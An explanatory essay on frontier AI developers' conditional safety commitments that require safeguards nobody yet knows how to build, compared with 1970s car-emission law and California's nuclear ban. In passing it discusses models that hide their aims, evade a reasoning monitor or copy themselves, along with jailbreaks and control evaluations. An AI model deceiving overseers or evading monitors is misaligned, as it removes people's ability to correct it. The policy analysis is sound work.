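# Safety commitments whose required safeguards depend on unsolved research problems

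## What a conditional safety commitment promises when its safeguard does not exist

Companies that train the most capable AI models publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued the first in September 2023, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, followed that December. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and whose staff worked out the original proposal for such policies. Most of the policies centre on a conditional promise, now usually called an if-then commitment. The company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay training or release until they are. These abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon,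 mounting serious cyberattacks and doing AI research without people.

For some of these abilities, developers promised safeguards that nobody knew how to provide. The clearest example is good evidence that a model is not pursuing harmful goals of its own. Promising to have such evidence before going further is a very different commitment from promising to install a filter, though the two can be worded almost identically.

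### The parts of the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of if-then commitments, wrote a primer on them for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. The primer centers on the risk of a chatbot that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it for harm. A chatbot with the same expertise would make it available to anyone.

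The commitment starts from a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. Here it is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he suggests a chance above 10 percent for someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise.

Testing for that directly would mean recruiting such people, giving some of them the model and others only a search engine and textbooks, and seeing who managed to make a weapon. Nobody can run this experiment, so developers approximate it. They can have participants work with a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory difficulties, or have a human expert stand in for a future model over chat to learn where advice helps most. When Karnofsky wrote, they most often just asked the model questions about biology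 and chemistry. Answering questions is easier than coaching someone through the real task, so a poor score is evidence that the model is well short of the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by acting on test results that fall short of the ability they fear.

If the model does have the ability, the developer must provide two safeguards. It may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting the advice. It must also store the model so that terrorists are very unlikely to get the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), because anyone who has them can train the model to stop refusing.

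A developer that cannot manage both safeguards should not release the model or even keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Karnofsky also allows the developer to drop this commitment if a rival that is not following it is close to building something more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) has a stricter escape clause. The developer may continue only after exhausting other ways of reducing the danger, and must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe.

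Conditional safety commitments were attractive in 2023 partly because people who disagreed about AI could accept the same one. Someone who thought dangerous abilities were decades away expected to pay only for some testing, while someone who thought they were close expected real protection soon. METR made this argument, and it is a good one, but it leaves out the cost of the required safeguard. Sceptics who turn out to be wrong about when the abilities arrive have to pay for that safeguard, and if nobody knows how to build it, nobody can tell them how much they have agreed to spend.

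### Safety cases and interpretability

Not every safeguard is a piece of equipment. For the worst abilities, what a developer has to produce may be an argument.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The definition comes from British defence guidance of 2007, and the aerospace industry also uses the method. A safety case has an objective (what counts as safe enough), an argument, the evidence for it, and a scope within which it holds. The developer writes it, and someone inside or outside the company reviews it. The company has to explain why its test results show that the risk is acceptable, so a list of the tests it has run is not enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment has borrowed the name but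 neglected much of the practice, especially using the case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards.

Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), sort the possible arguments that a model is safe into four groups. A developer can argue from inability (the model cannot do the harm), control (the measures around the model would stop it), trustworthiness (the model could do the harm but will not) or deference (AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe). Painter, METR's policy director, pointed out in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that developers were relying on inability in early 2025. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer can no longer argue from inability and has to argue from control or trustworthiness. An argument from trustworthiness needs some account of why the model behaves as it does.

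Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good, and nobody writes its goals in directly. A model that does well in a test may therefore behave well everywhere, or only when it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers hope to distinguish these possibilities by examining those computations. If they could, their findings would be evidence for a safety case about the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as people intend.

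### Three ways for a safeguard to be missing

Sometimes a safeguard is missing because nobody has finished building it. In October 2024, Anthropic described its plans for the third of its AI Safety Levels, the numbered sets of safeguards in its policy, while its teams were still developing those safeguards. Developers already knew how to build filters against misuse. They can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, have another AI system watch for them, and hire a "red team" to try to get past both protections.

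Calling these filters "designed but not built" slightly overstates how far along they were. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that reliable refusal was still an open problem with no guaranteed date for a solution, since users kept finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around the refusals. Still, people could measure progress by testing whether a red team could get the advice out of the model. Karnofsky, by then an Anthropic employee, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that much of the remaining work was coordination. Staff had to run the filters cheaply in live products, deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and get partner platforms to run them too, all of which goes faster with more money and people.

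The science needed to show that a model has no harmful goals does not yet exist. In its first policy, which Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that the higher levels might need "research or technical breakthroughs" and that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". Painter acknowledged in 2025 that the arguments about alignment might still not be technically possible. A developer can fund the research, but it cannot predict how much a result will cost or when it will come. There is also no agreed test, like the red team's attack on a filter, that would show when the work was done.

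Security against the strongest states is missing for another reason. Much of the know-how exists, but governments hold a good part of it. Security is usually measured on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation, with Security Level 5 (SL5) at the top. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker that SL5 must withstand as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To hold off such an attacker, a developer would cut its network off from the outside world, confine each store of weights to a single building, physically limit how fast data can leave it, and build to the standards that American intelligence agencies set for rooms holding secrets.

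A company can buy some of what SL5 requires if it starts years ahead. It also needs protections built into AI chips, and chip makers take years to develop these. For vetting staff, Thiergart and colleagues propose what they consider the closest a private company can feasibly come to a government clearance, but they leave open whether it is enough. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) states more bluntly that SL5 needs measures "far beyond what private firms can provide", and that each extra layer costs a firm much more while the benefit spreads across society.

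These categories overlap. Thiergart and colleagues consider reliably detecting poisoned training data an open research problem, so even a government with every legal power could not achieve the whole standard just by ordering it.

### A promise to stop for an unknown time

A developer that makes an if-then commitment with a pause pledge promises either to have the safeguard or to stop. It can keep that promise whatever the state of the science, because not starting a training run requires no breakthrough. A developer can't honestly promise an unsolved safeguard without the option to stop, since nobody can guarantee a discovery.

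A missing safeguard changes how much a conditional commitment promises. Suppose a model reaches the threshold at time *T* and the safeguard is ready at time *S*. If *S* is later than *T*, the developer must stop for *S* − *T*; otherwise there is no stop. For a misuse filter, the developer can roughly forecast *S* and bring it forward by hiring, so it can reasonably plan for a short stop or none. For evidence about a model's goals, nobody can usefully forecast *S*, and the safeguard may never be ready. For security against states, *S* depends on what governments and chip makers decide. Meanwhile, the developer's own research brings *T* closer. A company that says it will have an unsolved safeguard "or pause" is committing to stop for a period it cannot predict, unless the missing research or outside help arrives in time.

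METR's staff wrote in 2023 that some abilities would require advances in basic science that would take a long and unpredictable time, and that a developer "might commit to an indefinite pause" in that case. Companies have seldom said this so directly. Microsoft promises to pause "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", which makes an open-ended pause sound like a wait for something certain to arrive. OpenAI promises, at its highest capability level, to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the standard for that level.

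The policies also differ in what they promise to stop. METR found terms for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and terms for halting development in eight, and the two groups do not fully overlap. Amazon, for instance, promises to withhold a model from release. That leaves some dangers in place, because someone can still steal an unreleased model, and developers may be able to catch some failures, such as a model hiding its aims from them, only during training.

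An open-ended stop also gives developers less reason to invest in safety before they reach the threshold. METR hoped that these commitments would drive safety work forward, and Painter reports that leaders do hire more people for security or safety when they realise it could delay their next model. This incentive works when leaders can see that more effort would shorten the stop. Karnofsky found the requirements beyond Anthropic's third level "daunting and abstract", and saw few ways to work on them besides long shots and gradual improvement. He reported that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect models against state attackers by then without pausing, "potentially for years", or restricting the models almost as severely. Karnofsky was defending a change to Anthropic's policy when he wrote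 this, and Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to, which they say requires starting the slow work on buildings and chips now.

### If the threshold arrives first

A developer whose model reaches the threshold before the safeguard is ready can pause, invoke the escape clause, or drop the pledge and explain why (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 2026). It can also decide that the threshold has not been reached, rewrite the threshold, or accept a weaker safeguard. Developers can combine these options.

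A developer that pauses keeps its promise, but it may lose its place among the leading companies, and the world may be no safer if rivals carry on. These risks are the argument for escape clauses. Using one also keeps the promise, at least to the letter. Under METR's wording, the developer has to announce that its own work is unsafe, but under a looser clause it only has to point to a competitor. Painter thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their limits because someone else had broken theirs. He hoped they would say so openly, since governments might know how to deal with several companies that all admit they can no longer manage the risk.

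Withdrawing the promise is even simpler, because the policies began as voluntary documents and all twelve companies provide for revising them. Williams and Freund prefer an open withdrawal to a promise that nobody will keep, but they also think that dropping a pause pledge makes a company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

A developer may also judge that its model has not reached the threshold, and it may be right. But Karnofsky conceded in his Carnegie Endowment paper that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous ability, so many cases are left to judgement. The company usually makes that judgement itself, knowing that it would be far more expensive to find that the model has reached the threshold. Painter feared that developers would end up making half-hearted cases that their models lacked abilities they in fact had. Outsiders are poorly placed to check.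 In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues found little external assessment of whether companies follow their policies, and no standard audits.

Rewriting a threshold can be an honest correction, since the early definitions were guesses. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the first tests and safeguards might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Timing is probably the best clue to whether a change is an honest correction, and a definition that changes when a model is already close to the threshold deserves more suspicion than one that changes well before.

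Accepting a weaker safeguard is the hardest course to recognise. Google DeepMind allows itself to treat its security as adequate if it matches the security of other models with similar abilities, so the standard can fall for every company at once. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they appoint, can accept any remaining risk. Outsiders can at least compare the misuse filter a company installed with the one it promised, but if the company never specified a safeguard, they have nothing to compare the substitute with.

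## Laws of the 1970s that required technology not yet invented

Lawmakers set conditions that nobody could yet meet long before AI developers did. Lawyers call a regulation technology-forcing if it sets a standard that no existing product can meet and leaves firms to find a way of meeting it. The best-known American example is the 1970 law on car emissions, which gave carmakers about five years to meet its standards. In 1976 California instead set a condition with no deadline, barring new nuclear plants until someone had solved the problem of their waste.

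### Car emissions

During the 1960s, federal officials could set emission limits only as strict as existing technology allowed, and the technology improved slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals recounted this history in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). It helps explain what Congress did next, because limits tied to existing technology give companies a reason not to improve that technology when they would have to pay for the improvements.

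Congress wrote emission targets for cars into the *Clean Air Amendments of 1970*. Cars of model year 1975 had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. Cars of model year 1976 had to emit at least 90 percent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 cars actually did. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) translated these cuts into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Manufacturers needed an EPA certificate to sell a new model and faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold without one.

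Congress also allowed manufacturers to ask EPA to suspend a standard for one year. EPA could agree only if the delay was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith to meet the standard, and the company had shown that the technology was not available. EPA could not grant the suspension if a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences, or anything else EPA knew, indicated that the technology was available.

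Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972, including Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester. The evidence covered 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits, and nobody had driven a car with a complete 1975 system for 50,000 miles. The Academy had reported in January that the necessary technology was not available, though it thought the larger companies might meet the limits if, among other things, drivers could replace worn-out parts and buy low-lead fuel. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, refused all five applications in May.

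He was relying on the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system in which a metal catalyst helps to turn hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide and water. Engineers already knew that it worked. They did not know whether it would keep working in ordinary cars for years, so EPA had to predict this, using the formula

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

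To predict how emissions would change as Ford's cars aged, EPA multiplied them by about 0.8, which assumed that the cars would get cleaner. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor would put its final emissions at 0.24 grams, well within the limit, while the Academy's would put them at 0.75 grams, nearly double the limit. General Motors had done little testing of the type of converter EPA preferred, so EPA took the emissions of General Motors cars with no converter and calculated what they would be with converters that had been run mostly on Fords. EPA based its prediction for the whole industry on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical General Motors car.

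The manufacturers sued EPA and won most of what they wanted in February 1973. The D.C. Circuit rejected their argument that "available" meant available in 1972, because engineers could keep improving a system until production began. But EPA needed good reasons for a prediction that contradicted nearly all the test results, and the court thought it had left too many of its assumptions unexplained.

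The judges also disagreed with EPA about which mistake would be worse. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued at the hearings that the agency could correct a wrong refusal to suspend the standard by relaxing it later, but probably couldn't correct an unnecessary suspension. The court thought an unnecessary suspension would add little pollution, because it would last only one year and model year 1974 cars already had to emit 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars. It considered a wrong refusal more serious. EPA could then, in theory, shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended, though the court was sure the agency never would.

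The court instead expected the standard to be relaxed at the last minute, to whatever level the slowest of the big companies could reach. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors, would then have paid to equip its factories for a standard that no longer applied, and the extra controls would have made its cars drive worse than its rivals'. When people expect a deadline to slip, the firm that takes it most seriously loses the most. The court hoped that a single, strictly limited suspension would avoid this problem by giving companies relief early enough to plan, and that the limits for 1976 could then be absolute.

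The court gave EPA 60 days to reconsider. In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the suspension and set interim limits for 1975 of 1.5 grams of hydrocarbons and 15 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, with stricter limits in California. To meet these limits, carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models. Lead in petrol ruins the catalyst, so the converters depended on an EPA order that petrol with almost no lead be on general sale by July 1974.

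Congress postponed the 1976 deadline after the oil embargo of 1973. The Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act of 1974 moved the limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to 1977 and the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1978. It also let EPA suspend the first two limits for another year, which EPA did in March 1975. That year, President Ford asked Congress to modify the car provisions again as part of an energy bill, according to a draft statement in Loen and Leppert (1975), *Auto Emission Standards*, a White House staff memorandum.

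Congress did so in August 1977, weeks before the 1978 models went on sale. Those models did not meet the limits then due to take effect, so the companies and Congress were in almost exactly the position the court had described. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that the 1977 amendments "adjusted the auto emission standards". They delayed the original hydrocarbon limit until model year 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit until 1981, and raised the limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams to 1.0.

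Manufacturers met the hydrocarbon limit in 1980, five years late. Most met the carbon monoxide limit in 1981, six years late, though EPA let some models exceed it until 1983. The nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile did not return until model year 1994, after Congress amended the Clean Air Act again in 1990.

The law failed as a timetable but did much better at getting the technology built. Nobody can say when converters would have arrived without it, but members of Congress had worried about car exhaust since the 1950s with little result, and converters were on the road within five years of the act. The interim limits were much of the reason, because each time the final standard was postponed, carmakers still had to meet a weaker one that required real work.

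### California's ban on new nuclear plants

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and in 1976 the United States had nowhere to put it permanently. That year California's legislature barred the state Energy Commission from certifying new nuclear plants until the commission found that a way to dispose of high-level waste had been demonstrated and had federal approval. A companion provision set a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel. The legislature exempted certain plants, including Diablo Canyon, which opened in the mid-1980s and still operates.

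A power company that wanted to build in California could do very little to satisfy this condition. The federal government is responsible for permanent disposal, so the company had to wait for it to act.

Pacific Gas and Electric, the owner of Diablo Canyon, argued that the federal Atomic Energy Act preempted such a state law. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ban in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the decision surprised many observers because the Court had been deferring to the federal nuclear regulator in other cases.

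The Court held that the federal government regulates radiation safety, while a state may decide whether it needs a power plant and whether the plant is worth the money. California had defended its law on economic grounds, arguing that without a disposal site, nobody could estimate what storing the waste would eventually cost. The Court accepted this as a legitimate reason to wait. On the majority's reasoning, the same ban would have been unlawful if California had passed it out of fear of radiation.

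The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but technical, legal and managerial problems have kept it from opening. Neither California's Energy Commission nor the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that a disposal technology exists, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' bill analysis, *AB 2647* (2026).

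The ban is therefore still law after fifty years, though support for it has weakened. In February 2026 California assemblymember Lisa Calderon introduced a bill to exempt some reactor designs, which would have effectively ended the moratorium, as Nuclear News reported in *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026). By May the legislature had turned the bill into an order for a study, according to ExchangeMonitor's *California lawmakers backtrack on removing state nuclear ban* (2026). An April version had asked the Energy Commission to recommend changes to the moratorium itself, according to the California Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). On 30 September the governor's office announced in *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026) that he had signed the bill.

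California is reconsidering its ban on new nuclear plants even though no one has solved the waste problem. The state has promised to get all its electricity from carbon-free sources by 2045, and *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (Penn, 2026) reports that lawmakers now worry much more about that goal than about spent fuel. If they lift the ban, it will be because the drawbacks of waiting for a solution have grown too large.

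The ban's long survival is weaker evidence of resolve than it looks. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and did not start again for about thirty years, mainly because of cost and falling demand, so for much of its time in force the ban may have prevented few plants that anyone wanted to build. But it did affect planning. According to Calderon, state agencies left nuclear power out of their 2021 models of a carbon-free grid because of the ban, even though nuclear power met their definition of clean energy. The new law lets the agencies study nuclear power while the ban remains in place.

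### How the two laws compare

| | Car emissions | California's nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the condition | Congress | California's legislature |
| Who judged whether it was met | EPA, by testing cars | The state Energy Commission, after federal approval of a disposal technology |
| Who could grant an extension | EPA for one year, subject to review by the courts; beyond that, Congress | Nobody needed to, as there was no deadline; the legislature could exempt plants or repeal the ban |
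| What non-compliance cost | No right to sell the model, and up to $10,000 for each car sold illegally | No permit for a new plant |

The regulated companies did not set the condition or decide whether they had met it in either case, but they still had influence. Carmakers supplied most of the test results that EPA used in 1972, and after the one-year suspension ended they could take their case to Congress, which postponed the standards twice.

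The Clean Air Act's penalty was much harsher on paper than California's ban on new nuclear plants. A company that sold 100,000 cars without a certificate could owe $1 billion. This was a real threat to one company that fell behind its competitors, but not much of a threat to all the big carmakers together, because the government could not realistically penalize them all at once. California could enforce its ban for decades because existing plants kept running and the state could get power from other sources.

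These cases can't show how a company will treat a condition it wrote for itself, because both rules were law and the companies could not withdraw them. EPA could also measure a car's emissions in grams per mile on a test stand, while no instrument gives a comparable reading of an AI model's goals. Even with that measurement, EPA spent 1972 arguing over cars that nobody had built yet. The cases also can't show what a deadline or a ban achieves when the basic science is missing, because the converter was unfinished engineering and the waste site depended on the federal government.

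## 2023 and 2024: the first company policies leave their hardest safeguards undefined

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and compared it to the testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before they sell a product. But carmakers in the 1970s had to satisfy the EPA, while Anthropic wrote its own standard and would judge for itself whether it had met it. The policy also barely defined the safeguards for the highest risk levels. OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024, both with similar gaps at the highest levels.

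### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic wrote the policy to prevent models from directly causing catastrophes, by which it meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous germs. Strictly, an ASL is a set of safeguards, but people also use the term for a model that needs them.

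| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe (a chess program, for example) | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to add much to a search engine | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for ASL-3 abilities |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low level of ability to act on its own | Security that would probably stop everyone except states, and expert red-teaming that finds no serious route to catastrophic misuse |
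| ASL-4 | Anthropic would define this before training an ASL-3 model | Only a tentative sketch |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Before training a model at a higher level, it had to put that level's "containment" measures, mostly security, in place. It also needed the "deployment" measures, such as misuse filters, before anyone used the model, including its own staff. If its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to comply with these requirements, it would pause training, delay release, or both. Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the RSP in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies.

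A pause pledge only helps if the developer notices the threshold in time, and this also depended on unsolved research. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and every time their "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from real danger. A model just below the trigger at one test would then be at most four times past it at the next, leaving a margin of at least 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). A year later, Anthropic acknowledged that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence.

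If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put that level's containment measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, senior staff would lock down the weights and decide whether to delete them. So if a model had come close to ASL-4 while that level was still undefined, Anthropic would have had to define it before continuing. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

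Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules substantially only in extreme circumstances, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to prevent it. An ordinary competitor moving faster would not have justified this. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case in public as far as possible. It also refused to treat a model as less dangerous because other companies' models were just as bad, since this could start a race to the bottom. But its board could amend any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing the board.

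### What Anthropic promised about ASL-4

In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its ASL-4 measures "may require methods of assurance that are unsolved research problems today". It gave the example of using interpretability to show, from a model's internal mechanisms, that the model was unlikely to behave in certain catastrophic ways.

Anthropic offered this as an example of what ASL-4 might need, so it did not specifically promise an interpretability result. The policy's own sketch was broader, calling for enough progress in interpretability, alignment training and model testing to make an "affirmative case" that Anthropic's models would not try, on their own initiative, to undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe. It also called for outside audits, and for security that would make theft prohibitively costly for a state, even one with help from a significant number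 of employees and from the model itself. Anthropic expected the security alone to require new research and several years of planning.

Anthropic guessed that a model would need ASL-4 safeguards if it could copy itself and survive in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. A model might also need them if its stolen weights would greatly speed up a malicious AI programme. The company warned that the final version of ASL-4 would probably look very different.

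Anthropic said in 2023 that it left ASL-4 undefined because it did not yet know enough to define it. The highest biosafety levels cover germs that already exist, but nobody had built a model that would need ASL-4, and any safeguards written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". This argument is reasonable, though limited. Karnofsky later supported it by remarking that many early tests might soon look ill-conceived, and a detailed but wrong ASL-4 might have been worse than none.

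In February 2026 Anthropic repeated this explanation and added a second. It wrote that it had recognised in 2023 that some of the later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. It said it had hoped that by the time models became capable enough to need them, the danger would be obvious and governments would help. The 2023 policy includes only the first explanation. Had it included the second, readers would have had reason to ask at once what would happen if that help did not come, rather than wait for the company to learn more and publish the next version.

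Whether Anthropic kept its promise to define ASL-4 in time depends on which version of the promise one uses. Anthropic committed in its announcement to writing the ASL-4 *measures* before it reached ASL-3. The policy's formal list of commitments covered only the ASL-4 *evaluations*, the tests for identifying an ASL-4 model, and another passage added a definition of ASL-4 capabilities. Anthropic had to have both the evaluations and the definition before it trained an ASL-3 model.

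Anthropic roughly kept the narrower promise. On 31 March 2025, it clarified which capability thresholds would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's chemical, biological or nuclear weapons programme. It also separated its existing AI research thresholds into two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at most two months after adding the weapons threshold, while the AI research thresholds had existed in some form for longer. However, the policy's deadline was the training of an ASL-3 model, which happens before release, so the weapons threshold may have been late even on this reading.

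Anthropic did not keep the broader promise. In February 2026, nine months after ASL-3 took effect, it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". By then it required staff to write an affirmative case about misalignment for any model that could automate entry-level research, but it did not specify how strong the evidence had to be.

ASL-3, the level with defined safeguards, had much more effect than ASL-4. Anthropic credits the RSP with pushing it to develop the filters that ASL-3 required, and the company managed to run them at reasonable cost. ASL-3 seems to have worked like the interim limits on car emissions, as a demanding standard that engineers could work towards. ASL-4 had no such standard, so it did not create comparable pressure.

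### OpenAI sets a result and leaves the method open

In its first Preparedness Framework, published as a beta version in December 2023, OpenAI said it would rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in several categories. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, these included cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and persuasion, and OpenAI would run its tests at least every time effective compute doubled.

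OpenAI gave each model two scores, one before safeguards and one after. It would release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that score was high or below. OpenAI therefore had to stop developing any model that still scored critical after every available safeguard.

OpenAI's framework specified how much risk could remain, so it did not have to say what would reduce that risk and had no visible gap like Anthropic's undefined ASL-4 safeguards. It did ask for dependable evidence that a critical model was aligned well enough not to start critically dangerous tasks without instructions. That evidence is very close to Anthropic's affirmative case, and OpenAI did not know how to produce it either.

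The approach also depends heavily on the scoring. If a company cannot say how a safeguard works, it will struggle to say how much the safeguard lowers the score. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework as better than expected, but found it very vague in places and thought the critical thresholds were too high. If he was right about the thresholds, a model could become extremely dangerous before the duty to stop applied. A high threshold also delays when the company has to admit that a safeguard is missing.

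### Google DeepMind and the model that can evade its monitor

Google DeepMind announced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and called it exploratory (Google DeepMind, 2024). The first version dealt mainly with people misusing models. The second version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025), added a section on a harder problem, "deceptive alignment", the company's term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

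Google DeepMind set two capability thresholds. A model reaches the first when it understands its own situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that it might seriously undermine human control without extra precautions. The safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Google DeepMind planned to write a safety case to justify relying on the monitor, and to check the monitor with "control evaluations", in which a red team tests whether the safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get around them.

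The company defined its second, higher threshold as the point at which the monitor, the only safeguard it had named, is no longer good enough. It listed the replacement as "Future work" and said it was researching the question.

| Version | Safeguard at the lower level | Safeguard at the higher level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | No such level | No such level |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning | "Future work" |
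| 3.0 (September 2025) | The same, but only as an illustration | "Future work", also as an illustration |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Safeguards that fit the risk, or a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies | Google DeepMind removed the level |

The second version also said that if readily available safeguards were not enough, the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until they were. Google DeepMind added that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on whether other companies adopted something similar. Seven months later, in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind dropped the sentence about a hold from its account of response plans. It also declined to say what level of misalignment risk it would accept, saying that its thresholds were only illustrative.

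Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, restores the lower level as a "tracked" threshold, a new category for risks that are significant but not severe. A model that reaches it must go through regular risk assessments. The Substack post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company also raised its security standard for misuse risks. Version 3.1 is therefore stricter than its predecessor in several respects, but the second threshold is gone. It was the only place where Google DeepMind had marked a level for which it had no safeguard. None of the company's thresholds now depends on whether a model can evade its monitor. The company instead covers severe misalignment risk through its thresholds for AI research ability, for which it requires a safety case and lists general measures, including monitoring, auditing and alignment training.

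At the tracked level, Google DeepMind can also accept the risk without relying on safeguards if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This is an argument from trustworthiness, and the company does not say what evidence would be enough. The misalignment safeguards apply to release and to high-risk uses inside Google, but the company does not require any of them before training continues.

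Google DeepMind has begun to apply the new levels. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the risk of losing control of its latest model against both the tracked and the critical thresholds. The report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of that research are becoming automated.

### The Seoul commitments

By the spring of 2024, governments wanted more companies to write such policies. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May, Britain and South Korea announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies had signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a policy before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The policy would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain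 how the company would avoid exceeding them.

The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds. This is as clear a pledge to pause as any company has made. It covers the case where the necessary safeguards have not yet been developed, and it makes no exception for competition.

The weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company chooses its own thresholds. The commitments encouraged companies to take advice on them, including from their home governments, but gave nobody else the power to set or enforce them. A company that sets no threshold for a risk has therefore promised nothing about that risk. For example, Google had signed the commitments, but version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework contained no criteria for acceptable misalignment risk.

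METR compared the twelve company policies in force by December 2025 and found that only eight have terms for halting development, the more demanding half of the Seoul pledge. It gave no count of how many policies specify the safeguard that would allow development to resume.

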